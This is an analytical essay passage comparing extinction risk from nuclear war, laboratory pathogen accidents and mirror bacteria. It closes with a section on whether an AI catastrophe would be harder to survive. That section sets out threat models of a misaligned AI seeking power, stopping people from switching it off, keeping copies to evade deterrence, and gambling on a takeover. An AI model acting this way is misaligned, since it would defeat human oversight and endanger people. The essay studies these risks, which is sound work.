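The superforecasters' figure looks odd beside the one from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Both work out to about 0.05% a year, but a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, eighty times the death toll in the later survey. Perhaps the tournament's forecasters expected the danger to grow after 2045. Or people may give about the same probability for any terrible war, however many people it would kill.

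Even so, a risk of 0.05% a year adds up to about 5% over a century, and 0.24% a year to about 22%. Nuclear war is likely enough to take seriously on either figure.

### From warheads to famine

Blast, burns and radiation would kill people mostly in and around the places attacked. The argument that people would die worldwide depends on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and blocks sunlight, causing crops to fail. Each step is uncertain, and the uncertainties accumulate.

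#### Warheads and fires

The world had 12,331 nuclear warheads in 2025, down from a peak of 70,300 in 1986, according to *Ending Nuclear Weapons, Before They End Us* (Abbasi, 2025). The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study ordered by the US Congress, criticised earlier research for modelling wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, or for assuming that a country would fire its whole arsenal. It considered the use of about half more likely. It proposed four scenarios for future modelling: 2,000 warheads for a large war between major powers, 400 for a moderate one, 150 for a regional war, and a single detonation.

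It is harder to predict what those warheads would set alight. A nuclear explosion ignites material kilometres away, and the blast that follows can blow out some of the flames but leave smouldering rubble that starts new fires. If enough fuel is burning at once, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries smoke upwards. The committee found that researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than in forests. The cities that burned in the Second World War may be poor guides, because building materials and fire standards have changed since.

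#### The dispute over soot

How high the soot rises is one of the most important factors in this sequence. Soot in the lower atmosphere comes down within days or weeks, much of it in rain, but soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the weather and can stay there for years.

In 2007 the climate scientists Alan Robock, Owen Toon and their colleagues modelled a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs against cities. They assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would rise high enough to spread around the world, and their model showed years of cooling. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war of the same size but also modelled how the fires would burn and how high the smoke would rise. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on climate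 was small.

Robock's group objected that Reisner's team had simulated a suburban area with too little fuel to produce a firestorm like one in a dense South Asian city. Reisner's team ran further simulations with more fuel and stood by its conclusion. Vasco Grilo, whose very low estimate of nuclear extinction risk appeared earlier, adjusted the two groups' figures to a common basis and calculated that Toon's work implies about 68 times as much soot in the stratosphere per unit of explosive yield as Reisner's.

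The National Academies committee didn't settle this dispute. It ran no models of its own and didn't connect any of its four scenarios to an outcome. It found good evidence that intense fires can push smoke into the lower stratosphere, but it called the removal of particles by rain and cloud a major unknown. It asked for different groups to run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

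*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided after the report came out. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to deliver its own assessment in 2027.

#### Cooling and harvests

If a lot of soot did reach the stratosphere, the land would cool quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall would shift within about two weeks. Damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light. The National Academies committee noted that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. It also warned that the oceans could stay cooler for decades after the smoke had gone. Most models of crops and ecosystems have covered gradual warming, and the committee cautioned against assuming that sudden cooling would just have the opposite effects, because farmers and wildlife would have almost no time to adapt.

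The best-known famine study, published in 2022 by Lili Xia and colleagues including Robock and Toon, assumes that 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot have already reached the stratosphere, then models the effects on climate, crops and fisheries. Anyone who accepts Reisner's account of the fires will think the larger amounts unrealistic, however good the crop model is. The 150-million-tonne case, which produced the estimate of more than 5 billion deaths, assumes 4,400 detonations, over twice the number in the National Academies' largest scenario.

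In Xia's results, survival also depends heavily on sharing food. If people ate all the edible crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and divided the world's food equally, each person would have about 2,380 kilocalories a day in the second year after a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot. That is well above the 1,910 that Grilo takes as the minimum. With 150 million tonnes, each person would have only 1,080, slightly less than a body uses at rest.

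Grilo interpolates between those results and estimates that the world would no longer have enough food at about 84 million tonnes of soot. If international food trade stopped, the threshold would fall to about 10 million tonnes, because countries that import food would go hungry while others had enough. Trade might well stop in a war large enough to produce that much soot.

Other assumptions in the study may overstate the famine. Xia's team assumed people would eat all stored food in the first year, and left out changes such as hardier crops, greenhouses, and foods that need little sunlight, including mushrooms and seaweed. Nobody knows how many of these a shattered economy could manage, but farmers and governments would surely try some.

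### Survivors and recovery

Even the worst of these famines would leave a very large number of people alive. For the population to fall below 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction, more than 99.9999% of humanity would have to die. In the 150-million-tonne case, everyone would starve if food were divided equally, but people wouldn't divide it that way. If only some people were fed, the same food could keep a little over half the population alive on 1,910 kilocalories a day. This grim distribution would make extinction much less likely.

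The survivors would also be spread unevenly. Grilo calculates from Xia's data that Australia's output of major crops and fish would be 24% above normal in the second year, even with 150 million tonnes of soot. Teams in the 2022 tournament pointed to New Zealand, Madagascar and the highlands of Papua New Guinea, which are unlikely targets and contain areas that depend little on global trade or technology. One team argued that extinction would require some of the big nuclear powers to try to kill everyone else along with themselves, and to succeed.

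Luke Oman, a co-author of Robock's 2007 research, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would have between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction. This was only a guess, but Oman took nuclear winter seriously enough to help model it. His estimate is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' medians, which imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, 200 times his higher figure.

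Some authors are less confident that anyone would survive. Willis and colleagues say that severe ecological damage after a nuclear war could cause human extinction, and Abbasi warns that a fraction of today's arsenal could cause a severe mass extinction. But they don't identify what would kill the last people in the places best able to feed themselves. Fallout might, but Congress left it out of the National Academies' study. The famine models also left out a second war and an epidemic among hungry survivors, either of which would make matters worse.

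#### Whether collapse would be permanent

A stronger argument for treating nuclear war as an existential danger is that people would survive but might not be able to rebuild. Governments, power grids, fuel supplies and finance could fail together, with each failure making the others harder to repair. Survivors would have to rebuild without the most easily reached coal, oil and ores, which earlier generations had already used. They might never get beyond subsistence, or a later disaster might kill them all.

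However, a war would leave most of the world's buildings and infrastructure standing. Grilo cites an estimate that a Russian first strike, the largest any country could make, would destroy about 65,000 square kilometres, an area smaller than Portugal and equal to about 3.4% of the world's urban land. Books, tools and trained people would survive in countries that weren't attacked, and scrap metal in ruined cities is easier to use than ore. Grilo thinks a full recovery would be extremely likely, even from a worldwide collapse.

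I think the area destroyed matters less than what happens in the places left intact, because a city that isn't hit can still fail if its food and fuel stop arriving.

Hundreds of millions of people with working farms and governments would still start from a far better position than humanity did when it invented agriculture.

Civilisation might also recover from a nuclear war but turn out worse. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that, in the very long run, the war's most important effect could be on the values of the civilisation that recovered. A recovered world under a permanent tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe, and models of soot and crops can't estimate how likely that is.

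### Why two estimates differ by a factor of 1.7 million

Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over a century, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. Grilo puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year, or about 1 in 170 billion. Ord's estimate is roughly 1.7 million times Grilo's.

Grilo shows his working, which makes it possible to see where the gap comes from. He multiplies three numbers. The first is a 1.31% yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, taken from a forecast on Metaculus. The second is a 4.22% chance that this leads to a war with enough soot to leave the world short of food. The third is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that the shortage ends in extinction:

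0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰

He then combines this with a much lower figure, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, which he derived from deaths in past wars. He uses the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together:

√(5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 5.93 × 10⁻¹²

The three-step calculation is about 18,000 times lower than Ord's yearly figure, and the averaging lowers it by a further factor of 93.

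Neither the chance of war nor the dispute over soot can account for the 18,000. Even if a nuclear war broke out every year and always caused a worldwide food shortage, Grilo's method would give a yearly extinction risk of only 1 in 1,000,000, a tenth of Ord's figure. For the fires, Grilo fits a wide distribution to both Reisner's and Toon's figures instead of simply siding with Reisner, and the distribution's average is slightly higher than Toon's.

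The result therefore depends almost entirely on the figure of 1 in 1,000,000. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in an average year is about one in a million. Grilo oddly applies that figure to humanity in a global famine, which treats a year of nuclear winter as no more dangerous to humans than an average year is to a typical mammal species. He considers the result compatible with Oman's guess, which is 10 to 100 times higher, because Oman was considering more soot.

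The difference in outcome affects the same step. Ord didn't publish such a breakdown, but if he accepted Grilo's first two numbers, his total would require about a 1.8% chance that a global food shortage became an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept both Ord's total and Grilo's three-step calculation by believing that about 2% of such famines would lead to permanent collapse and only one in a million would kill everyone. Grilo wouldn't accept both, because he expects survivors to recover, so he and Ord disagree about the risk as well as using different definitions.

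The remaining factor of 93 comes from Grilo's use of a geometric mean, which a very low number can pull down a long way. If he had given each method an even chance of being right and taken the ordinary average, his answer would have been about 47 times higher. The ordinary average seems better here because one of the methods extrapolates to human extinction from wars that killed, at most, a few per cent of the world's population.

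The two estimates also cover different periods. Grilo's is for an average year between 2025 and 2050, while Ord's covers a century in which arsenals could grow again.

Extinction remains very unlikely even after correcting Grilo's weakest assumptions. Replacing the 1 in 1,000,000 with Oman's higher guess and dropping the figure from past wars gives a probability of about 1 in 180,000 over a century. At the nuclear experts' rate of 0.24% a year, there is about a 17% chance by 2100 of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people. For nuclear war to match the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, more than 2% of such wars would have to kill everyone, and many of them would be too small to cause a nuclear winter. A 2% chance of permanent collapse after a worldwide famine is harder to dismiss, because research on soot and harvests doesn't cover whether the survivors would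 rebuild.

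## Could a laboratory accident kill everyone?

Laboratory accidents have killed people outside the laboratory, and research may already have caused a pandemic, but no known pathogen combines the traits it would need to kill everyone. For an accident to cause extinction, a dangerous microbe would first have to escape, by infecting a worker or in some other way. It would then have to spread among people outside the laboratory despite local efforts to stop it, become a pandemic and kill almost everyone. Past accidents are a reasonable guide to the early steps, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether a pandemic could kill that many people.

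### The record of infections and escapes

Laboratory workers have often caught the microbes they study. The microbiologist Robert Pike collected reports of 4,079 infections between 1930 and 1978, 168 of them fatal. A 2023 review in *The Lancet Microbe* by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found 309 infections and eight deaths worldwide from 2000 to 2021, along with 16 escapes of a pathogen from a laboratory. Both counts are surely too low, because laboratories seldom publish their accidents and workers with mild symptoms may never suspect they were infected at work.

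Most of these infections did not spread beyond the worker, but a few did. In 1978 smallpox from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building. Her mother caught it from her and survived, and no one else was infected.

SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed about a tenth of its known victims, escaped from laboratories at least three times after the 2003 epidemic ended. Researchers in Singapore and Taiwan caught it later that year and infected nobody else. In Beijing in 2004, two laboratory workers fell ill, and one of them infected her mother and a nurse, who passed it on. The outbreak had nine cases, and the mother died. Health officials stopped it by isolating patients and quarantining hundreds of their contacts.

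The deadliest confirmed release happened in April 1979, when anthrax spores drifted from a Soviet military plant over the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's government admitted the truth only in 1992. The plant was part of an illegal weapons programme rather than legitimate research. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so the deaths were limited to the area near the plant.

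#### Two disputed pandemics

H1N1 influenza disappeared in the late 1950s and returned in 1977, first in China and the Soviet Union. Flu viruses mutate constantly, yet the returning strain closely matched strains from about 1950, so someone had almost certainly kept it frozen. It spread worldwide but caused fairly mild illness, mostly in people too young to have been exposed to it before.

A laboratory escape would explain this, but so would a vaccine trial that went wrong. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, a 2015 defence of his own experiments, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier points out that researchers in 1977 worked with little containment and tested live strains on people. He concludes that nobody knows what happened. Either would be a research accident, but a failed trial would be little evidence that modern laboratories leak.

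Officials still disagree about how COVID-19 began. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens found that most of the available evidence pointed to natural spread from animals. It couldn't rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the records the group asked for.

American agencies are divided over the origin of COVID-19. The FBI, the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA have favoured a laboratory-related origin, the CIA with low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin when the government published their views in 2023. In March 2025 German newspapers revealed that Germany's foreign intelligence service had in 2020 put the chance of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95%.

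The estimated rate of laboratory pandemics depends more on these two cases than on thousands of minor infections. If research caused neither, there have been no laboratory pandemics since 1945, and the rule of three used earlier for nuclear war gives the same upper bound of about 3.7% a year. If research caused both, the average rate has been about 2.5% a year.

### From an infection to a pandemic

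In 2011 two teams, including Fouchier's, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely spreads between humans, but it has killed around 60% of people with confirmed infections. Critics feared that an accident with the new strains could start a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS while its biosecurity advisers, the NSABB (2016), weighed the risks and benefits.

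The best-known estimate of the danger appeared two months later, when Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the steps together:

expected deaths = infections per laboratory-year × chance of wide spread × share of humanity infected × world population × share of patients who die

A laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year. The result was offered as an illustration for others to correct. Fouchier disputed nearly every factor in the calculation, and his own version gave a result tens of millions of times lower.

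| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier, for his own laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A worker catches the virus, per year | 1 in 500 | Under 1 in 1 million |
| The infection then spreads | 1 in 20 to 3 in 5 | Under 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 |
| Both happen, per year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

#### The chance of an infection

Lipsitch and Inglesby started from accident reports. American laboratories licensed to handle especially dangerous microbes had four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. The true rate at that level was probably higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other levels. A US government institute recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% a year for each full-time worker.

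Fouchier replied that none of the four infections involved a virus, so he started with a rate below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He then lowered it to account for the precautions at his laboratory in Rotterdam. He divided it by ten for the sealed cabinets, the training and the rule that people handle animals in pairs, then multiplied it by 0.35 for vaccination and by 0.2 for the antiviral drugs that staff take after a possible exposure. With ten people working there, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

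The first of these objections changes the estimate less than it seems to. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, pointed out that even with no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 2,044. That is about 0.15%, close to their original 0.2%. They called the factor of ten arbitrary, and Fouchier conceded that no exact figure existed. They also argued that he had counted some protections twice, since many of the workers in the data behind the 0.2% already had vaccines and prompt treatment.

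Precautions inside one laboratory can't help if a pathogen leaves it unnoticed. In 2014 staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made three such mistakes. They sent out anthrax and Ebola material that they wrongly thought was harmless, and a flu sample that they didn't know contained a dangerous bird flu. The recipients had no reason to take the same precautions as the senders.

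#### The chance that it spreads

The estimated 5% to 60% chance of wide spread came from several models, including a simulation in which 10% to 20% of infections with a transmissible flu virus escaped control. Fouchier thought this range suited a pandemic already moving through an unprepared population rather than a single vaccinated worker under close monitoring. He divided the estimate by 100 because vaccination and drugs would make the worker shed less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would limit the worker to at most one contact instead of about 100, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets rather than people.

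Lipsitch and Inglesby thought, from the clinical evidence, that vaccination and drugs would cut infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8 at best, not 100. Quarantine also works only if somebody notices the infection before it spreads. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and quarantine stops 99% of transmission from the other nine, it reduces average transmission by a factor of only about 9.

Fouchier's whole calculation has the same weakness. He multiplies the safeguards' failure probabilities as if they were independent, but a single unnoticed exposure defeats both the drugs and the quarantine. His total also leaves out accidents like the CDC's. If there were a one-in-a-million chance each year that someone carried the live virus out by mistake, and a one-in-ten chance that it then spread, the probability of spread by that route alone would be more than 3,000 times his highest figure for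 all routes together.

His objection to applying average accident rates to an unusually careful laboratory is stronger. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already said their figures might be too high because of extra containment and vaccination, and thought impartial assessors should decide how much to lower the estimates for these precautions.

#### The number of deaths

Past flu pandemics infected about 24% to 38% of the world's people. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied that range by a population of 7 billion and a death rate among patients of 1% to 60%. Their printed result is 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but the inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The "2 million" looks like a slip, since only the 17 million figure fits their final answer of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

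An expected death toll is an average over outcomes. By their figures, nothing happens in at least 999 years out of 1,000, and millions of people or more might die in the remaining year.

Fouchier considered both ranges unrealistic, because the 60% death rate omits people whose mild infections nobody recorded and because no ferret that caught his virus through the air had died. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that only six ferrets had caught it that way, and six survivors are compatible with a death rate as high as 46%. They also noted that Fouchier had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". A main reason for the experiments was to learn which natural strains threaten people, and they argued that studying a ferret-adapted strain is a poor way to do this if the adaptation makes it harmless to people.

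### Gryphon Scientific's assessment

The US government wanted an answer from somebody without a stake in the research, so the National Institutes of Health commissioned a study from Gryphon Scientific. In the resulting report, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) and his team traced thousands of possible routes from individual mistakes to an infection, then modelled outbreaks with and without public health measures. In the models, only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious flu viruses started a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks became pandemics.

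Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, quotes figures from the draft. For seasonal flu, about 2% of infections in laboratory workers would start a local outbreak, and about 20% of those outbreaks would cause a pandemic:

0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004

This 0.4% chance for each infection is 12 to 150 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5% to 60%. Klotz, a scientist at a Washington arms-control centre, objected that the step for local outbreaks was unnecessary and that removing it would raise the result fiftyfold. The objection is odd, because a pandemic has to start as an outbreak somewhere. It is less clear whether as few as 2% of infected workers would start one. Gryphon's models assume that laboratories monitor their staff's health and isolate anyone exposed, so that share again depends on how often an infection goes unnoticed.

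The number of infections was even harder to estimate. Gryphon knew of none in 20 years at about 100 American laboratories, mostly working on seasonal flu. It therefore assumed that three had gone unreported, and estimated one pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz found it hard to believe that so many laboratories had gone so long without an infection. Workers who caught seasonal flu would probably assume they had caught it at home.

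He also used Gryphon's figures to estimate the danger from airborne bird flu. Assuming a 5% death rate and a quarter of the world infected, he calculated about 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year, or 820 with his fiftyfold correction. Even the corrected number is below Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of 2,000. Klotz still favoured a ban, arguing that no ethics board would approve an experiment it expected to kill 16 people a year.

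Gryphon's staff didn't consider their absolute risk estimates reliable. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that missing data had forced them to compare kinds of research instead of measuring the risk of each. They judged human error to be the main source of danger. In their scenarios, a ventilation fan was roughly 30 times less likely to fail than a person was to respond wrongly to the alarm. Yet they found only one study with error rates taken directly from biological workplaces, which covered animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took most of the other rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

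Their results were more useful for showing which research was most dangerous. Casagrande reported that a flu strain as contagious as past pandemic strains, with a death rate of at least 5%, would be a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain then known. Every other combination of traits his team considered was less dangerous than the 1918 virus.

The team also judged that the natural SARS and MERS viruses had only a minimal chance of causing a pandemic. Four years later a related coronavirus caused one. It was a different virus, so the judgement may have been correct, but an assessment of known pathogens can't cover those that nobody has yet found or made. If research caused either of the disputed pandemics, an estimate of one in 750 years or longer also looks optimistic, though it covers only American flu laboratories.

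### Why a pandemic leaves survivors

Even the worst case in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation would have left more than 5 billion people alive, so an accident would have to be far deadlier to cause extinction.

One obstacle is that epidemics run out of people to infect. In the simplest model, a disease that each patient initially passes to two others dies out after reaching about 80% of the population, even if nobody takes precautions. In practice people stay at home, avoid strangers and close borders, and they try harder to avoid infection when the disease is deadlier. Some live on islands or in remote settlements where infected travellers may never arrive.

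Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that to kill everyone, a disease would have to overcome rare genetic resistance, reach remote populations and defeat medical treatment. Evolution may also favor less deadly strains, since a microbe that kills or disables its host quickly has less time to spread.

There have been exceptions to these limits. After European diseases reached North America, the Massachusett people lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%. These were small populations without immunity, often facing several new diseases at once, and their losses were among the most extreme known. A loss of 98% worldwide today would still leave 160 million people. Disease has wiped out species, mostly amphibians, but the only mammal Millett and Snyder-Beattie could name was a rat confined to Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean.

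Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated from 200,000 years of human existence that the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. That limit covers natural pandemics but not pathogens altered in a laboratory. A trade-off between killing hosts and spreading also limits how dangerous pathogens become through evolution, but researchers altering a pathogen are not bound by it.

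Civilisation might never recover from a pandemic even if many people survived, according to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. A pandemic would leave farms, buildings and libraries intact, which would make rebuilding easier than after a nuclear war. But it could kill the people who run power stations and water supplies on every continent within months.

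### Putting a number on extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the existential risk from biology in three ways. One was the 2008 Oxford survey, whose participants put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. Another was the calculation from Gryphon's estimates in the opening section. Its result is between 1.6 and 80 in a million over a century, at least 250 times lower than the survey's 2%.

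Their third method extends the pattern of past attacks. In chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as common. If that pattern held for the largest attacks, about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks that large would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million. The same method applied to biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

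That is a very long extrapolation from incidents that mostly killed nobody. It also concerns deliberate attacks, so only the calculation from Gryphon's figures has much bearing on accidents. Removing the half that covers misuse leaves a risk between 1 in 1.25 million and 1 in 25,000 over a century. The previous section's corrected estimate for extinction by nuclear war, 1 in 180,000, falls inside this range, so these methods can't show whether nuclear war or a laboratory accident is the greater extinction risk.

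The comparison with AI is less close. At the highest accident rate in the calculation, 0.4% a year worldwide, the chance of a laboratory pandemic by 2100 is about 26%. About 1 in 70 such pandemics would have to kill everyone to match the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. Nothing in the history of disease supports a figure that high for the pathogens laboratories handle today.

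### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror-image bacteria, which might escape the usual limits. Many of life's molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins are built from left-handed molecules, and DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror-image bacterium, all of these would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade and a large investment. Some of them had previously hoped to help create mirror life.

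They worried that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems, which recognise invaders largely by molecular shape. The receptors that detect ordinary bacteria might not bind to the mirror version, and the enzymes that break bacteria down might not work on it. Differences in resistance between people would then offer little protection, because everybody shares the defences that would fail.

Isolation and caution might also fail. If a mirror bacterium could live in soil and water, it wouldn't need to pass from person to person, and staying at home wouldn't protect people from it. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, and it might infect animals and crops as well as people.

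All this depends on the bacterium being able to grow outside a laboratory. Much of the food available to ordinary bacteria would have the wrong handedness for it, so it might starve or grow too slowly to do harm. The scientists thought it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that some existing bacteria could too. Parts of the immune system and some antibiotics might also still work against it. No experiment has tested the whole chain of events, and it is hard to imagine how one could do so safely.

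The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe. They did not oppose work on individual mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce and may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror bacteria are the strongest reason to think a laboratory accident could one day kill everyone, but for now the danger is avoidable because they do not exist.

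### Rules on risky research

The American funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing risky proposals case by case. Its biosecurity advisers had also recommended a national database of accidents and near misses, which Gryphon's staff had urged. Ritterson and Casagrande compare the proposed database with aviation's reporting system. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington and killed 92 people, weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. American regulators then set up a system that lets people report incidents without being punished. Accident rates have since fallen by about two-thirds, though other improvements surely helped. The White House guidance of January 2017 did not include a similar system for laboratories.

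A broader American policy on dangerous pathogen research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and paused it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research grants for up to five years. By July the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of projects. The White House had 120 days to write the new policy, but missed the deadline in September 2025.

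Scientists still disagree about how much useful research a permanent ban would prevent. *Why Do Exceptionally Dangerous Gain-of-Function Experiments in Influenza?* argues that safer methods had already produced findings similar to nearly all those that defenders cite as valuable to public health. Casagrande's team saw more value in some of the coronavirus work, and considered certain experiments essential for developing animal models and testing treatments.

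Federal grant conditions don't bind a company that pays for its own experiments, so the 2025 order also called on officials to propose controls on privately funded research. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, whose biosecurity rules, such as checks on the sale of synthetic DNA, are aimed mainly at misuse. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop germ weapons but sets no safety standards for legitimate laboratories, and the World Health Organization's biosafety manual is not binding.

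## Would an AI catastrophe be harder to survive?

The superforecasters' ranking for extinction rests on the idea that an AI catastrophe would be harder to survive than a nuclear war or a pandemic. The argument for this has four premises. First, a misaligned AI system might have reason to pursue anyone who could stop it, whereas a war or an epidemic isn't directed at finishing off survivors. Second, fear of retaliation restrains governments but might not restrain a machine. Third, people can rebuild after a war or a plague, but perhaps not while the system that defeated them is still running. Fourth, if the system let people live but gave them no say in their future, that would still be an existential catastrophe. Each premise faces a serious objection, and all of them assume that AI becomes capable enough to escape human control.

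### An opponent with aims

An AI might behave like an opponent because power helps with almost any goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes this argument about systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as hacking, science or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells an example that a standard textbook credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI told to prove a mathematical conjecture takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Such a system would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't finish the proof if they did.

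Ordinary accidents differ from an AI catastrophe because the damage is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist the cleanup. Carlsmith considers an escaped virus a closer comparison because it multiplies and becomes harder to contain, but it can't anticipate what the people containing it will do.

His figures of about 14% for a trillion-dollar disaster and 5% for an existential catastrophe imply that more than a third of trillion-dollar disasters would end with humanity permanently out of power. That would be a steep escalation, because a trillion dollars is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. In May 2022 he raised the 5% estimate to over 10%.

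Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligent system, meaning one far better than people at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone, though not out of hatred. It would have a reason to remove people because they might switch it off or build a rival. People might also die as a side effect if the system used the land and energy they depend on for other purposes.

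However, a system that people could obstruct has a reason to stop them, which doesn't require killing them. Trying to kill everyone would take a lot of resources and provoke the strongest possible resistance. An AI that wanted to sell steel might take over a mine, or even a government, but it would gain little by killing its customers. Carlsmith himself notes that a misaligned system might be unwilling to harm people directly, if its training had removed that tendency but not others. He adds that it might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling useful services. It might also face other AI systems, some of them working for people.

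Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that people left free could still build a rival AI, so the system would have to control them very tightly. This is a good argument that the system would take power, but a weaker argument that it would kill everybody. Subsistence farmers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea couldn't build a rival AI, so a system that acted only against threats could leave them alone for a long time. They would be in more danger from a system that had a use for their land.

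### Whether threats would work on a machine

Nuclear deterrence relies on leaders knowing that an attack would lead to their own country's destruction. In a footnote, Carlsmith lists reasons deterrence might fail against AI. A system might have no "return address" to strike. It might also keep copies of itself in many places, need quite different conditions from humans to survive, and be immune to biological weapons.

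A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose an attempt to seize power succeeds with probability *p*. Compared with cooperating, success brings a gain *G* and failure a loss *L*. The attempt pays on average only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If a president could lose nine times as much from a gamble as he could gain, he would need better than a 90% chance of success to justify it. An AI system with copies elsewhere might lose only a ninth of what it could gain, so any chance above 10% would be enough. These ratios are invented, but they illustrate how a system with little to lose might take a gamble that a government would refuse.

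The objection is that people can change both *G* and *L* without threatening to bomb anything. Carlsmith compares this with hiring a contractor who cares only about his own income. The employer pays him for his work, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and relies on the law to deter theft. A system that achieved most of its goals by cooperating would gain little from seizing power. But this approach depends on people being able to catch a system that misbehaves, which becomes harder as systems become more capable. A threat to shut a system down also won't deter it if its developers plan to replace it next year however well it behaves.

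A misaligned system might also need people. Carlsmith points out that the world's infrastructure suits human use, and that factories for computer chips cost billions of dollars. Until machines could run the power stations, mines and chip factories, a system that killed the workforce would lose the power and hardware it needs to keep running. Its reason to keep people alive would weaken as companies automated more of the economy.

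People could also try to deter AI developers instead of the AI itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, considers a future in which countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. These threats would work on governments because they have plenty to lose.

Deterrence explains less than the other premises about why AI might leave fewer survivors. It mainly affects whether a disaster happens, although it can also stop a small nuclear war from growing into a large one. Nobody can deter a virus, so deterrence doesn't distinguish AI from laboratory accidents.

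### Recovering while the opponent remains

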